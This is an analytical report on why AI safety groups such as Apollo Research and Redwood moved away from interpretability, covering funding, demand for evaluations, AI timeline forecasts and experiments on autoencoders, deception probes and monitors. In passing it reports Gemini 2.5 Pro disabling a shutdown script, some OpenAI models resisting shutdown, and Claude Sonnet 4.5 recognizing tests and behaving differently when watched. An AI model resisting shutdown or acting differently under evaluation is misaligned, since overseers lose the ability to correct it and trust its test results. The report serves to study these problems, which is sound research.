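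Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes teams for scheming research, monitoring and governance, but no interpretability team. Scheming is a model's covert pursuit of aims its developers didn't intend. The scheming team's first priority is now studying how this behaviour might arise in future models, and its second is evaluating today's models. The monitoring team studies ways to catch failures in coding agents and sells Watcher, a product that can block the agents' actions. Apollo has therefore partly moved on from evaluations too, so a list that still calls it an evaluations group is slightly out of date.

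In the same update, Apollo expects misalignment to become harder to detect because models will be better at recognizing tests and reasoning about the people overseeing them. Models' written reasoning may also become less readable and less reliable. In 2023, Apollo said it studied models' internals because of this danger that models could fool their evaluators. By that argument, the need for interpretability grew while Apollo's interpretability team disappeared. Apollo might have answered that the available methods weren't good enough or that other organizations were better placed to develop them, but neither reason would imply that it thought the problem had gone away.

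### Funding, demand and focus as explanations

Without an explanation from Apollo, the likely causes can only be inferred from its circumstances. The simplest explanation is that it failed to find the large funder it wanted. Its project was too speculative to depend on nine months of funding at a time, and Open Philanthropy, its main known donor, may have come to value Apollo for other work. Open Philanthropy's first grant summary stressed interpretability, but a later one introduced Apollo as an organization that develops evaluations.

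In January 2026, when Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, it said that investors had offered more than it wanted to raise. Apollo did not resume its interpretability work, but lack of money could still explain why it stopped, because it raised the investment to build a product, starting with tools for monitoring AI agents. Investors' willingness to fund a monitoring product doesn't show that anyone would have funded years of independent research on toy models.

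Demand for Apollo's other work fits the record better. Apollo gave quickly growing demand for safety research and evaluations as a reason for becoming a company. That demand could have drawn staff and leaders' attention away from interpretability even if the research was going well. It could also have made Apollo more successful afterwards, which would make it a confounder in any comparison with the organizations that stayed. A group without existing demand for its evaluations couldn't expect the same benefit from leaving interpretability.

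The change of legal form is less informative, because Apollo had considered it from the beginning. In 2023 it told donors that it planned to become a public benefit corporation within a year. In its launch announcement, it said it might sell both auditing services and interpretability tools. Becoming a company therefore didn't require Apollo to give up interpretability, as Goodfire's business also shows.

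Hobbhahn still saw commercial promise in interpretability. In *The case for AGI safety products*, an essay about profitable tools that also help make very capable AI safer, he gives the example of interpretability tools that work on many kinds of network. In another version of the essay, which he published alongside Apollo's January announcement, he argues that a safety organization can sometimes learn at least as much from market feedback as from traditional research. He adds that what customers pay for has to be close to what would reduce extreme risks, because otherwise the business would pull its staff towards less useful work. Monitoring for coding agents may meet that condition, since a company that wants to stop an agent from leaking passwords has some of the same needs as one that fears scheming.

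Focus is a weaker explanation if it means doing fewer things. Apollo had three teams in December 2024, for evaluations, interpretability and governance, and it still had three in May 2026, with monitoring in effect replacing interpretability. But the new combination may be easier to manage, because research on how models scheme can help Apollo decide what a monitor should look for, and failures that customers report can help it improve both the research and the monitor.

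It may also have mattered that researchers left. Sharkey is now at Goodfire, but public profiles don't show whether he and others left because the research was ending or whether it ended because they left. Apollo's results could also have disappointed its leaders during 2025, though the optimism of December 2024 makes an earlier loss of confidence unlikely.

### Comparative advantage

An organization with two research lines can have a good reason to drop one that is going well. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, each producer should concentrate on the work for which it gives up the least of everything else. In a hypothetical case, organizations A and B can each complete 6 interpretability projects a year. If they did only evaluations instead, A could complete 12 and B could complete 4. Every interpretability project and evaluation is equally valuable, and an organization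 that splits its time evenly completes half as many of each.

| | Interpretability projects | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| A and B each split their time evenly | 6 | 8 |
| A does only evaluations, B only interpretability | 6 | 12 |

If A leaves interpretability and B takes it up full time, the two organizations together complete four more evaluations and the same number of interpretability projects. A was just as good at interpretability as B, and its projects hadn't become less valuable. The total number of evaluations rises because A could have completed two in the time it spent on each interpretability project, while B could have completed only two-thirds of one.

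A may even be the better interpretability group. If it could complete 7 interpretability projects a year instead of 6, the even split would produce 6.5 interpretability projects and 8 evaluations. Specializing would then produce half an interpretability project less and four more evaluations, which is still better if the two kinds of project are equally valuable.

The argument depends on B taking over A's work. If B has no money to expand, A's departure removes three interpretability projects a year and adds six evaluations, which may be worthwhile but leaves the field of interpretability smaller. B's research also has to be a reasonable substitute for A's. Apollo denied this in December 2024, when it argued that existing research followed the companies too closely and that the field needed an independent organization. If Apollo was right, other groups may not have replaced what interpretability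 lost when Apollo left.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team lists comparative advantage among its criteria for choosing problems, though it used the idea to choose work within interpretability. Apollo has not said that it reasoned from comparative advantage. Growing demand for its evaluations is what one would expect if comparative advantage had led it away from interpretability, but a group that had lost confidence in the research and had something else to sell could have a similar record.

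### Public statements as evidence

Most of these documents also included appeals for money or business. Apollo asked for donations twice in its December 2024 report, where it expressed optimism about interpretability alongside its search for a large funder. Leahy described a breakthrough and invited new business partners in the same retrospective. These appeals don't make the statements false, since Apollo had reason to seek funding for research it believed in. But an organization seeking funding has little reason to dwell on any private doubts.

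Admissions of failure are more believable when they go against the speaker's interests. Apollo's report of mostly negative results is good evidence for that reason. Its complaint about fundraising is probably accurate too, although it also supported the case for long-term grants. Leahy's statement that most of Conjecture's ideas had failed is less damaging to him than it looks, because the failures make the eventual success more impressive.

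Silence is harder to interpret. If organizations never explain nine out of ten of the research projects they end, and do so at the same rate whether or not the research failed, an outsider learns nothing about failure from a missing explanation. Apollo didn't mention interpretability when it became a company, and readers shouldn't take this as a tactful admission of failure or as a sign that the research was going well.

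Announced plans are also poor forecasts. Apollo launched under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that manages the money and legal affairs of a project without its own legal entity, and expected to become independent within 6–12 months. In a December 2024 report, it expected to do so in the next quarter, but it did not announce its independence until January 2026. Its plan for a larger interpretability team comes from the same report, so it is evidence of what the leaders wanted then rather than of what they were likely to do.

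Apollo stated in its job advert that it had no interpretability vacancies. This is probably reliable, because Apollo wanted to attract applicants and had nothing to gain from turning away good ones. But Apollo may still have had interpretability researchers that October, since an organization can stop hiring for a team well before closing it.

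## Whether shorter AI timelines explain the pivots

Redwood, Conjecture and Apollo gave different reasons for changing course, or gave none, but shorter timelines could explain all three pivots. Between 2022 and 2025, powerful AI came to seem nearer, so research that was slow to become useful lost value compared with research that people could use at once. Reverse-engineering a network is slow, while a test of a chatbot's behaviour can inform a decision within weeks. An organization could therefore have left interpretability without learning anything bad about it.

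Shorter timelines explain a particular pivot only if the organization's leaders shortened their estimates before deciding to pivot and would probably have stayed otherwise. Believing in short timelines is not enough, because leaders who had always expected powerful AI soon already had that reason to avoid slow research when they first took it up.

### A project that takes six years

Suppose an organization can do only one of two projects. An interpretability project would take six years and be worth 10 points, while a quicker project, such as a set of evaluations, would take one year and be worth 4. Either project is worth nothing unless it finishes before powerful AI arrives.

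If powerful AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, the interpretability project has a 70% chance of finishing before then and is worth 7 points on average. The quick project has a 95% chance and is worth 3.8 points. If the range is instead the next eight years, the interpretability project's chance falls to 25% and its average value to 2.5 points, while the quick project is still worth 3.5. The organization should now choose the quick project, even though the interpretability project would take no longer than before and be worth just as much if it finished in time.

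People usually quote a forecast as the date by which arrival is as likely as not, but forecasts with the same date can favor different projects. In the eight-year case, there is an even chance of arrival within four years. If that remains true but the other half of the probability lies more than ten years away, the interpretability project is worth 5 points and the quick one still 3.5, so the slow project is again the better choice.

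The six years could also shrink. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents" because its experiments run entirely on computers and researchers can test the results. If AI systems could do most of the research, the progress that brings powerful AI closer would also speed up interpretability. Tan adds that in 2025 the bottleneck moved from running experiments to reviewing the agents' work and trusting it. An organization that counted on this help would need it to arrive well before AI became dangerous, and to come from systems that weren't sabotaging the research.

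### How forecasts moved

Metaculus, a website that combines public forecasts, provides several dated estimates. One of its questions is about "weak AGI", a limited form of artificial general intelligence. To qualify, a single system must pass several tests, such as solving the maths section of a US college entrance exam and exploring all 24 rooms of a video game.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that on 31 October 2022 Metaculus gave a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2028. On 24 March 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported an estimate of a little over two years, or about mid-2025. A few months later the estimate had moved later, to January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

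The Decoder also gives an estimate of October 2042 from about a year earlier. That date is approximate, but it implies that the largest change, of roughly 14 years, came before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Anyone who followed Metaculus had therefore already seen most of the shortening. People often credit ChatGPT with it, though. A comment in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030*, for instance, mentions "the dramatic shortening in timelines due to chatGPT". ChatGPT may well have changed the minds of people who had paid little attention to AI.

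Weak AGI may also be the wrong milestone. On the day Metaculus put it a little over two years away, Leong reported an estimate of about ten years for a more demanding kind of AGI. A six-year project is unlikely to finish before weak AGI but has a reasonable chance of finishing before the more demanding kind.

Forecasters also disagreed. In October 2022, superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave about a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030. Different definitions may explain part of this gap. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable. An organization's reasons for hurrying therefore depended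 partly on whose forecasts it trusted.

Timeline estimates moved in both directions again in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a summary of a podcast episode, they shortened sharply after OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reason at length before answering, then lengthened as the models' limitations became clear.

| Date | Releases, events and forecasts | Organizations |
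|---|---|---|
| Late summer 2022 | | Conjecture has the first ideas for its new direction |
| 31 October 2022 | Metaculus: even chance of weak AGI by 2028 | |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT released | |
| December 2022 | | Redwood's leaders question their interpretability work |
| 25 February 2023 | | Conjecture announces Cognitive Emulation |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 released | |
| 24 March 2023 | Metaculus: weak AGI around mid-2025 | |
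| 30 May 2023 | | Apollo launches with interpretability and evaluations |
| Mid-2023 | Metaculus: weak AGI in January 2026 | |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Summit | Apollo demonstrates a deceptive model |
| Late 2023 | | Redwood finishes its first control paper |
| June 2024 | | Goodfire begins |
| December 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 | Apollo wants a larger interpretability team |
| April 2025 | | Goodfire announces a $50 million round |
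| During 2025 | Forecasts shorten, then lengthen | |
| October 2025 | | Apollo has no interpretability vacancies |
| December 2025 | | Google DeepMind's team explains its pragmatic turn |
| January 2026 | | Apollo becomes a company and cites demand |
| May 2026 | | Apollo lists no interpretability team |

Conjecture's change began before ChatGPT was released, and Redwood's doubts came before GPT-4. Apollo started an interpretability team eleven weeks after GPT-4, soon after Metaculus had given the shortest of these estimates. The hypothesis would predict the opposite for a typical organization. The order of events can rule out some causes but can't confirm any, because there were so many releases in these years that almost any decision would fall within a few months of one.

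### Customers for evaluations

Demand for evaluations also grew in these years and could have produced some of the same pivots. In November 2023 the British government held an international AI Safety Summit, and Britain and the United States began setting up institutes to study and test AI models. For the summit, Apollo, then five months old, prepared a demonstration in which a language model under pressure deceived its user.

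In its one-year report, Apollo Research (2024) listed more work of this kind. The UK institute hired it to build tests of deceptive abilities, and it looked for weaknesses in an OpenAI service for customizing models before its release. It also advised an AI company on the part of its safety policy on deception. It had two commercial contracts and seven philanthropic sources of funding at the time. By December 2024, Apollo had tested o1 before its release, was expanding its partnerships with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was starting new ones with Amazon and Microsoft.

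AI companies needed these tests to make decisions about particular models. A government institute could also ask for a test of deception without deciding whether anyone would ever reverse-engineer a network. An evaluator could therefore find paying customers even if everyone expected powerful AI to be decades away.

Shorter timelines can also create demand for evaluations, which makes the two causes hard to separate. A government that expects powerful AI soon has more reason to pay for evaluations. Apollo could then have moved away from interpretability because its customers expected powerful AI sooner, even if its own leaders never changed their forecasts.

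The best evidence would be budgets and minutes from the months before a decision, which would show whether leaders were discussing forecasts or contracts. Without them, an observer can look for cases where shorter timelines and demand would have led to different behaviour. If demand was the cause, organizations should have moved only towards work that somebody wanted to buy. Redwood doesn't fit that pattern well, since its leaders thought they might have to join AI companies to get anyone to use their control research.

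Forecasts lengthened in 2025, which provides another test. An organization that had left interpretability because of timelines should have become somewhat more willing to return, while one that had left because of demand should have continued its new work as long as its contracts grew. Apollo did not return, but this is only weak evidence for demand, because an interpretability team is hard to rebuild.

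Apollo Research's latest change of priorities is harder to explain by demand alone. In May 2026 it put evaluations second, saying that they can't predict what the next generation of models will do. A group that only followed its customers would probably have kept evaluations first.

### Opposite choices from the same news

All these organizations could see the same releases and read the same forecasts, yet some people concluded that the field needed more researchers. If short timelines made interpretability a bad investment in general, everyone should have left it.

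In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He expected interpretability to take 5–10 years to become a reliable way of diagnosing problems in advanced models, like an MRI scan, so on his figures it could easily arrive too late. He still urged researchers to join the field and other companies to spend more on it. Anthropic itself aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, and was also investing in interpretability start-ups. Goodfire announced its $50 million round that same month, so investors were funding more interpretability research at a time when shorter timelines were supposedly making it less worthwhile.

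Amodei's position is consistent because he rejects some of the assumptions in the six-year example. He thinks more researchers could speed up the work. If extra staff cut the interpretability project from six years to three, its chance of finishing in time under the eight-year spread would rise from 25% to 62.5%, and its value from 2.5 points to 6.25, well above the quick project's 3.5.

He also writes that every advance helps, so a project that isn't finished in time may still be useful. Suppose each project earns its points evenly over its duration and keeps what it has earned when powerful AI arrives. Under the eight-year spread, the six-year project is then worth 6.25 points and the quick one 3.75.

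Amodei supports restricting chip exports to China. He believes the restrictions could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and democracies could use part of that lead to wait for interpretability to improve. If every arrival date in the eight-year case came two years later, the original six-year project would be worth 5 points and the quick project would be worth 4.

Any one of these changes is enough to reverse the choice, but they are more realistic for Anthropic than for a small nonprofit. Anthropic can study its own most advanced models from the inside and pay for a large team. It also has a commercial interest, since Amodei hopes to use interpretability to win customers in industries where companies must be able to explain their decisions. A nonprofit with nine months of funding can't assume it could halve a project's length by hiring.

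Three months before Amodei's essay, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, expected a similar timeline but ranked the work differently. In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025) gave 2027 as his median estimate for an AI that could replace a top researcher at an AI company. He had previously put the chance that models would fail to make good use of extra computing time while answering at about 30%, but o1 and o3 convinced him that this was unlikely to limit progress.

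Hobbhahn asked what AI companies should do if they had two or three years left, assuming no major breakthrough in interpretability in that time. His first tier included monitoring, control, evaluations, security and a better understanding of scheming. He put fundamental interpretability research in the second tier because he thought working out the fundamentals first was "too risky of a bet", though he still wanted people to continue it. He put simple probes for monitoring models in the first tier, since a company could run thousands of them at almost no extra cost. His ranking therefore favours methods that are ready to use, including some that read a model's internals.

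In an interview with Wiblin that September, Hobbhahn gave another reason to hurry. Models had become just capable enough to scheme in ways researchers could study, and their written reasoning was still mostly readable. According to the interview's summary, this opportunity might last only one to three years. This argument differs from the timelines hypothesis because it would make research on scheming urgent even if powerful AI were decades away. It also doesn't require giving up interpretability, which Hobbhahn named as one of several ways to detect deception.

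The same change in forecasts can therefore lead two organizations that used to make the same choice to choose differently. Suppose organization X needs six years to finish an interpretability project, while Y, which has more staff and better access to models, needs three. Under the 20-year spread, both choose interpretability. When the spread shrinks to eight years, X leaves for the quick project and Y stays. X then earns 3.5 points on average and Y earns 6.25.

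Leaving made X one point better off, because it would have earned only 2.5 points by staying. An observer who treats Y as a control group for X will instead conclude that leaving made X 2.75 points worse off. Y could finish sooner, which is why it both stayed and did better. The observer needs a stayer that would have taken about as long as X to finish the work, because choosing one that heard the same news is not enough to remove this bias.

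### How well the hypothesis fits each pivot

Apollo best fits the explanation that shorter timelines led to the pivots. Hobbhahn, who could change Apollo's agenda, was clearly thinking about timelines. His essay giving fundamental interpretability a lower priority appeared only 20 days after the optimistic December 2024 report, which he also signed. By the following October, Apollo had no interpretability vacancies.

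But the essay was a personal view, and its advice was for AI companies rather than Apollo. Short timelines were also not a new idea at Apollo. From April 2024, its official advisers included Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts Hobbhahn cites as an example of short timelines, and Apollo still wanted to expand its interpretability work eight months later. Another adviser was Tom McGrath of Goodfire, so Apollo was also hearing from someone who had committed to the field. If timelines were the only cause, we might expect Apollo to have kept hiring for quick interpretability work such as probes, unless it moved that work to its monitoring team. Timelines and demand probably both contributed, but the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

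The timelines explanation partly fits Google DeepMind's team, which changed its approach within interpretability. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team particularly values work that would pay off if AGI arrived in two to five years. But it also writes that quick feedback would matter even if AGI were 20 years away, and it attributes the change to disappointing progress and more capable models. Longer timelines might have made the change less urgent, but by the team's account there would still have been reason to make it.

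ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released too late to explain Conjecture's first ideas for its new direction, though they may have strengthened its commitment. On an undated page about that direction, Conjecture wrote that AI capable of transforming society might be in use within the next decade, which could leave enough time for a six-year project. Its founders may have expected powerful AI sooner, but there is no dated forecast from when they took up interpretability or when they began to look elsewhere, so these records don't show whether their estimates had changed.

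The hypothesis fits Redwood's departure from interpretability least well, because its leaders' doubts in December 2022 came mainly from their own results. It better fits their later turn to control, which began with a question about what to do right away. Dating the pivot to the first control paper rather than to the first doubts therefore makes timelines seem more important.

This report has no source for when the people who run Timaeus, EleutherAI and FAR.AI expected powerful AI. They may have expected it later than the groups that pivoted did, or they may have shared those groups' estimates and thought their research would be useful in time. If they expected it later, their results are a poor guide to what the groups that pivoted would have achieved by staying, because a group that thought it had only a few years would probably have chosen different interpretability projects.

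## What experiments on interpretability methods told both groups

Most of the important experiments on interpretability methods were public, so the nonprofits that stayed and those that pivoted could read the same results. A public result could explain why some pivoted and others stayed only if the two groups drew different conclusions from it, or if it mattered more to one group's plans. Unpublished results could more easily explain the difference, and Redwood never published most of the work that discouraged Greenblatt.

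Some organizations from both groups co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, which describes the methods' weaknesses. The most careful tests appeared in 2025, about two years after Redwood and Conjecture had turned to other work, so of the organizations that pivoted, only Apollo could have acted on them.

### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Researchers can't check a sparse autoencoder's features against the concepts a model uses, because nobody has a list of those concepts. They had mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately the features reproduced the model's original activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether the features helped with a practical task that simpler methods could also do.

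They collected 113 sets of labelled texts, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page or whether an athlete played basketball. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, and trained probes to predict the answers from the model's activations. Some probes used the activations directly, while others used the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random "yes" example a higher score than a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe has an AUC of 1.

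The comparison simulates two people, one with five standard methods and the other with the same five plus autoencoder probes. For each question, both choose the method that did best on a validation set and then try it on new examples. The second person chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 questions and did slightly worse on average. Adding a method can lower the score through a small selection bias, because a method may do best on the validation set by luck.

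Kantamneni and colleagues then made the task harder in ways they thought might favour autoencoders. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, flipped up to half the labels at random, and changed the test texts, for instance by translating them. On average, the autoencoder probes gave no meaningful advantage under any of these conditions.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* calls the new results "substantially more negative" than those in the same researchers' post from a few months earlier. An organization that read only the earlier post could have been more hopeful than one that waited for the paper.

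Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety, which was detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, wording that gets a model to ignore its safety training. They also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises absent from the training data.

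A linear probe, which takes a fixed weighted sum of the activations, scored about 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoders' reproductions of the activations. These probes scored about 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original activations when tested on familiar examples, and about 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoders therefore seem to discard some information that matters mainly for unfamiliar examples.

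The test was slightly unfair to autoencoders because one of their features helped the researchers fix a flaw in the data that also affected the linear probe. The feature responded to question marks, which showed the researchers that only the harmless examples contained questions. Correcting the data stopped the probe from learning the same shortcut. The researchers thought they might have found the problem without the autoencoder, and Kantamneni and colleagues did find such problems with simpler methods.

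The two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both, and both relied mainly on Gemma 2 9B and on autoencoders released by Google DeepMind, though Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core experiments on a Llama model. Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own". They gave autoencoders less priority because other groups had also reported failures, on tasks such as making a model forget dangerous knowledge, and clear successes were rare.

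Autoencoders have had successes since. In October 2025 Goodfire published work with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that put autoencoder probes into commercial use to detect personal information. Google DeepMind's team accepts this as an interesting counterexample but notes that the autoencoder was outperformed on English-only data.

In his December 2025 talk, Nanda said that autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations when researchers don't know what is happening inside a model, but that simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Most of these results fit that distinction. They could therefore have given a group that wanted to catch a known kind of misbehaviour reason to drop autoencoders, and a group that wanted to discover unexpected behaviour reason to keep them.

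### Probes for deception

Smith and colleagues report that Apollo's researchers tried both kinds of probe on deceptive behaviour in early 2025, and that the linear probes did better there too. Google DeepMind later called Apollo's study "a nice proof of concept" for monitoring deception, but warned that simple approaches to the problem had significant conceptual flaws.

Apollo stopped hiring for interpretability within the year, so discouraging results from its probes probably weren't the reason. But the success of linear probes could have made a specialist team seem less necessary. An engineer can train a probe from labelled examples without a theory of how the model works, and a monitoring team could use it as easily as an interpretability team could.

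In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish deceptive arguments from honest ones in models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The probes did no better than chance on the smallest models. They were right 70–80% of the time on models with more than 7 billion weights, and more than 90% of the time on versions of those models trained to reason at length.

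Even 90% accuracy would be too low for a probe to work alone. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches 90% of the deceptive responses and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones. In 100,000 responses, it would catch 90 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. The probe could still be useful as a first check that takes little compute, used to choose which responses get a more demanding one.

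Boxo and colleagues also searched repeatedly for directions in the activations that separated deceptive from honest responses, removing each one they found before searching again. They found about 20 in a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100 in some larger models. A probe that uses one of these directions can detect deception well without showing how the model came to deceive.

A good score may also reflect an easy test. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only a model's explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". Such a detector could do extremely well on a benchmark but fail against a model that planned its deception more carefully.

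### Parameter decomposition

Probes and autoencoders work on activations, which change with every input, while parameter decomposition works on the weights, which stay the same. The aim is to write the weights as a sum of simple components, only a few of which matter for any one input. In an imaginary network that can both close brackets and continue repeated text, a separate component might handle each job. Removing the bracket component should then not change the network's output on text without brackets.

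*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), Apollo's first paper on the approach, tried it on three toy models. One stored more features than it had neurons, another had to perform more calculations than it had neurons, and the third spread its representations over several layers. These tests are useful because researchers know roughly what a correct decomposition should find. The paper also listed the amount of computing required and sensitivity to settings among the problems still to solve.

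Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey called the first method impractical for these two reasons and proposed a replacement in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They did most of the work at Apollo and published it from Goodfire.

This line of research advanced substantially in 16 months, reaching language models in May 2026, when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues decomposed a small one in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They decomposed even its attention layers, which move information between words and which autoencoders have struggled to explain. They also traced how some of the components worked together on particular prompts.

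The result is still preliminary for safety. A company would want to know whether such a decomposition could expose deception in a large model, and whether it would find anything that a careful reading of the model's answers or a probe that takes little compute would miss. Decomposing a small model can't settle either question. In a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. They know the method best, but they are making a forecast about their own work.

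Anyone comparing stayers with leavers would also credit Goodfire with all of the method's success, although the method began at Apollo, one of the leavers. If the method eventually helps to detect deception, Apollo will deserve some of the credit. The early results can't explain Apollo's departure either, because its leaders found them encouraging and the researchers who kept working on the method improved it.

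### Google DeepMind's change of approach

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team explained why it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. It had spent much of 2024 trying to make sparse autoencoders reproduce activations more accurately with fewer features. The numbers improved, but the team couldn't tell how much the improvement mattered, because no method was likely to reproduce activations perfectly and nobody knew how much error was acceptable.

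The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on a practical task. It had predicted that probes using a few understandable features would work better on unfamiliar data, but in experiments on harmful requests they did not. The team now wants most projects to have a proxy task, a problem that researchers can measure on today's models and that resembles one they expect to face with more dangerous models.

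The team's main example is an Anthropic project on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests but had also become much better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from its activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

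Autoencoders did no better at this than the single pair of prompts. The team mentions an alternative explanation for the result but thinks it unlikely. The difference between the prompts might have included something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it caused the behaviour instead of revealing it.

A second example did not involve model internals. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving maths problems that it would soon be shut down, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. Another group later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.

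The team therefore recommends trying the simplest methods first, including ones that only observe a model's behaviour. It now also expects a stronger justification for projects on toy models or very small language models, because the quirks of these models may not appear in advanced ones. Redwood's study of GPT-2 small and Apollo's first work on parameter decomposition would both have needed that justification.

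The team still trains probes, alters activations and investigates why models behave as they do, and it still uses autoencoders to look for things nobody expected. Three weeks after its statement, it announced Gemma Scope 2, a successor to its public collection of autoencoders. The team also writes that complete reverse-engineering should continue as one of several approaches, and that it would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory, Timaeus's field, if it worked on real tasks.

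The team's members don't fully agree on how much research should follow curiosity alone. One reader replied to the team's statement by saying that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, but argues that too many interpretability researchers already prefer it, so an additional researcher would do more good working on a measurable problem.

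This case helps to distinguish a change of course caused by limited resources from one caused by lost confidence in the goal. The team has far more compute than any nonprofit and access to Google's most advanced models and their training data, so a shortage of these can't explain why it gave up on complete reverse-engineering. An interpretability nonprofit might therefore have lost confidence in that goal even with Google's resources.

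But resources may have affected what the team did next. It could work on practical problems inside Gemini without leaving interpretability. A nonprofit without access to the internals of the most advanced models has fewer such problems to choose from, and evaluations may be the closest practical work it can do.

The case also shows that calling a team a "stayer" can mean little. This team still qualifies because explaining models' behaviour from their internals remains a main part of its work. But the shutdown investigation wasn't interpretability by the definition used here, and neither is a probe that only raises an alarm. The team itself says its broader approach isn't really mechanistic interpretability.

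If the same researchers had done the same work at a nonprofit and renamed the nonprofit an evaluations group, an observer would probably have counted it as having pivoted. A group could also keep its name but replace its goals and methods. To decide whether an organization stayed, an observer therefore has to check what it was trying to find out each year and how.

### The dispute over the field's value

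In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott make the strongest public case against mechanistic interpretability, and it draws on more than the autoencoder results. They argue that neural networks are complex systems, like the weather, and that meteorologists don't forecast rain by tracking each molecule. They also point out that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a useful explanation must be short enough for a person to understand. If a paragraph could capture everything the model did, developers could presumably build a much smaller model.

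A shorter explanation has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think it will leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie. This is a serious objection to using a partial explanation as proof that a model is safe, but a weaker one to searching for a particular problem. Anthropic's researchers found that Sonnet 4.5's test results were misleading even though they understood little of what was happening inside the model.

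Google DeepMind's team thinks networks contain some clear structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, along with many messy rules that also affect performance. Greenblatt came to much the same conclusion from his small models. Redwood left the field, but the DeepMind team decided to work with the clear structure and accept that it would miss the rest.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list methods that disappointed. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a model's decision, but one study found that some maps barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. Another group thought it had found the meaning of a neuron in the language model BERT, but a different dataset suggested a different meaning. DeepMind spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and the explanation became less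 accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

Christopher Potts of Stanford answers several such objections in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He argues that biologists haven't given up on understanding living things, and that neural networks should be easier to understand because people built them and can run them repeatedly with the same result. He also lists cases in which analysis led to better models. In 2013, for example, two researchers used a new way of visualizing an image classifier to design another that set a record.

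Hendrycks and Hiscott chose methods that had failed, while Potts chose work that had succeeded, so neither list shows how often interpretability research succeeds, just as a list of surviving companies doesn't show how often companies survive. Potts also defines interpretability more broadly, counting almost any analysis of how networks learn and behave, while Hendrycks and Hiscott exclude their preferred research on patterns across many neurons. The near-perfect linear probe could therefore support either side, as a success for studying internals or as evidence against the more elaborate methods it beat.

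In August 2025, Potts conceded that he still had no safety success story to offer. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and instructions. As far as the public knows, neither step used the model's internals. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, Potts would rely on a huge amount of behavioural testing in the near term, while investing seriously in interpretability for the long term, when those tests began to fail.

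The work on Sonnet 4.5 came soon afterwards and is close to the example he lacked, because a behavioural test had failed and researchers used the model's internals to correct it. This work supports having people who can work with internals more than it supports any theory of how networks compute.

### Hindsight

Even if interpretability produces a reliable detector of deception, that wouldn't show that Redwood was wrong to begin leaving the field in December 2022, because its leaders could use only the evidence they had then.

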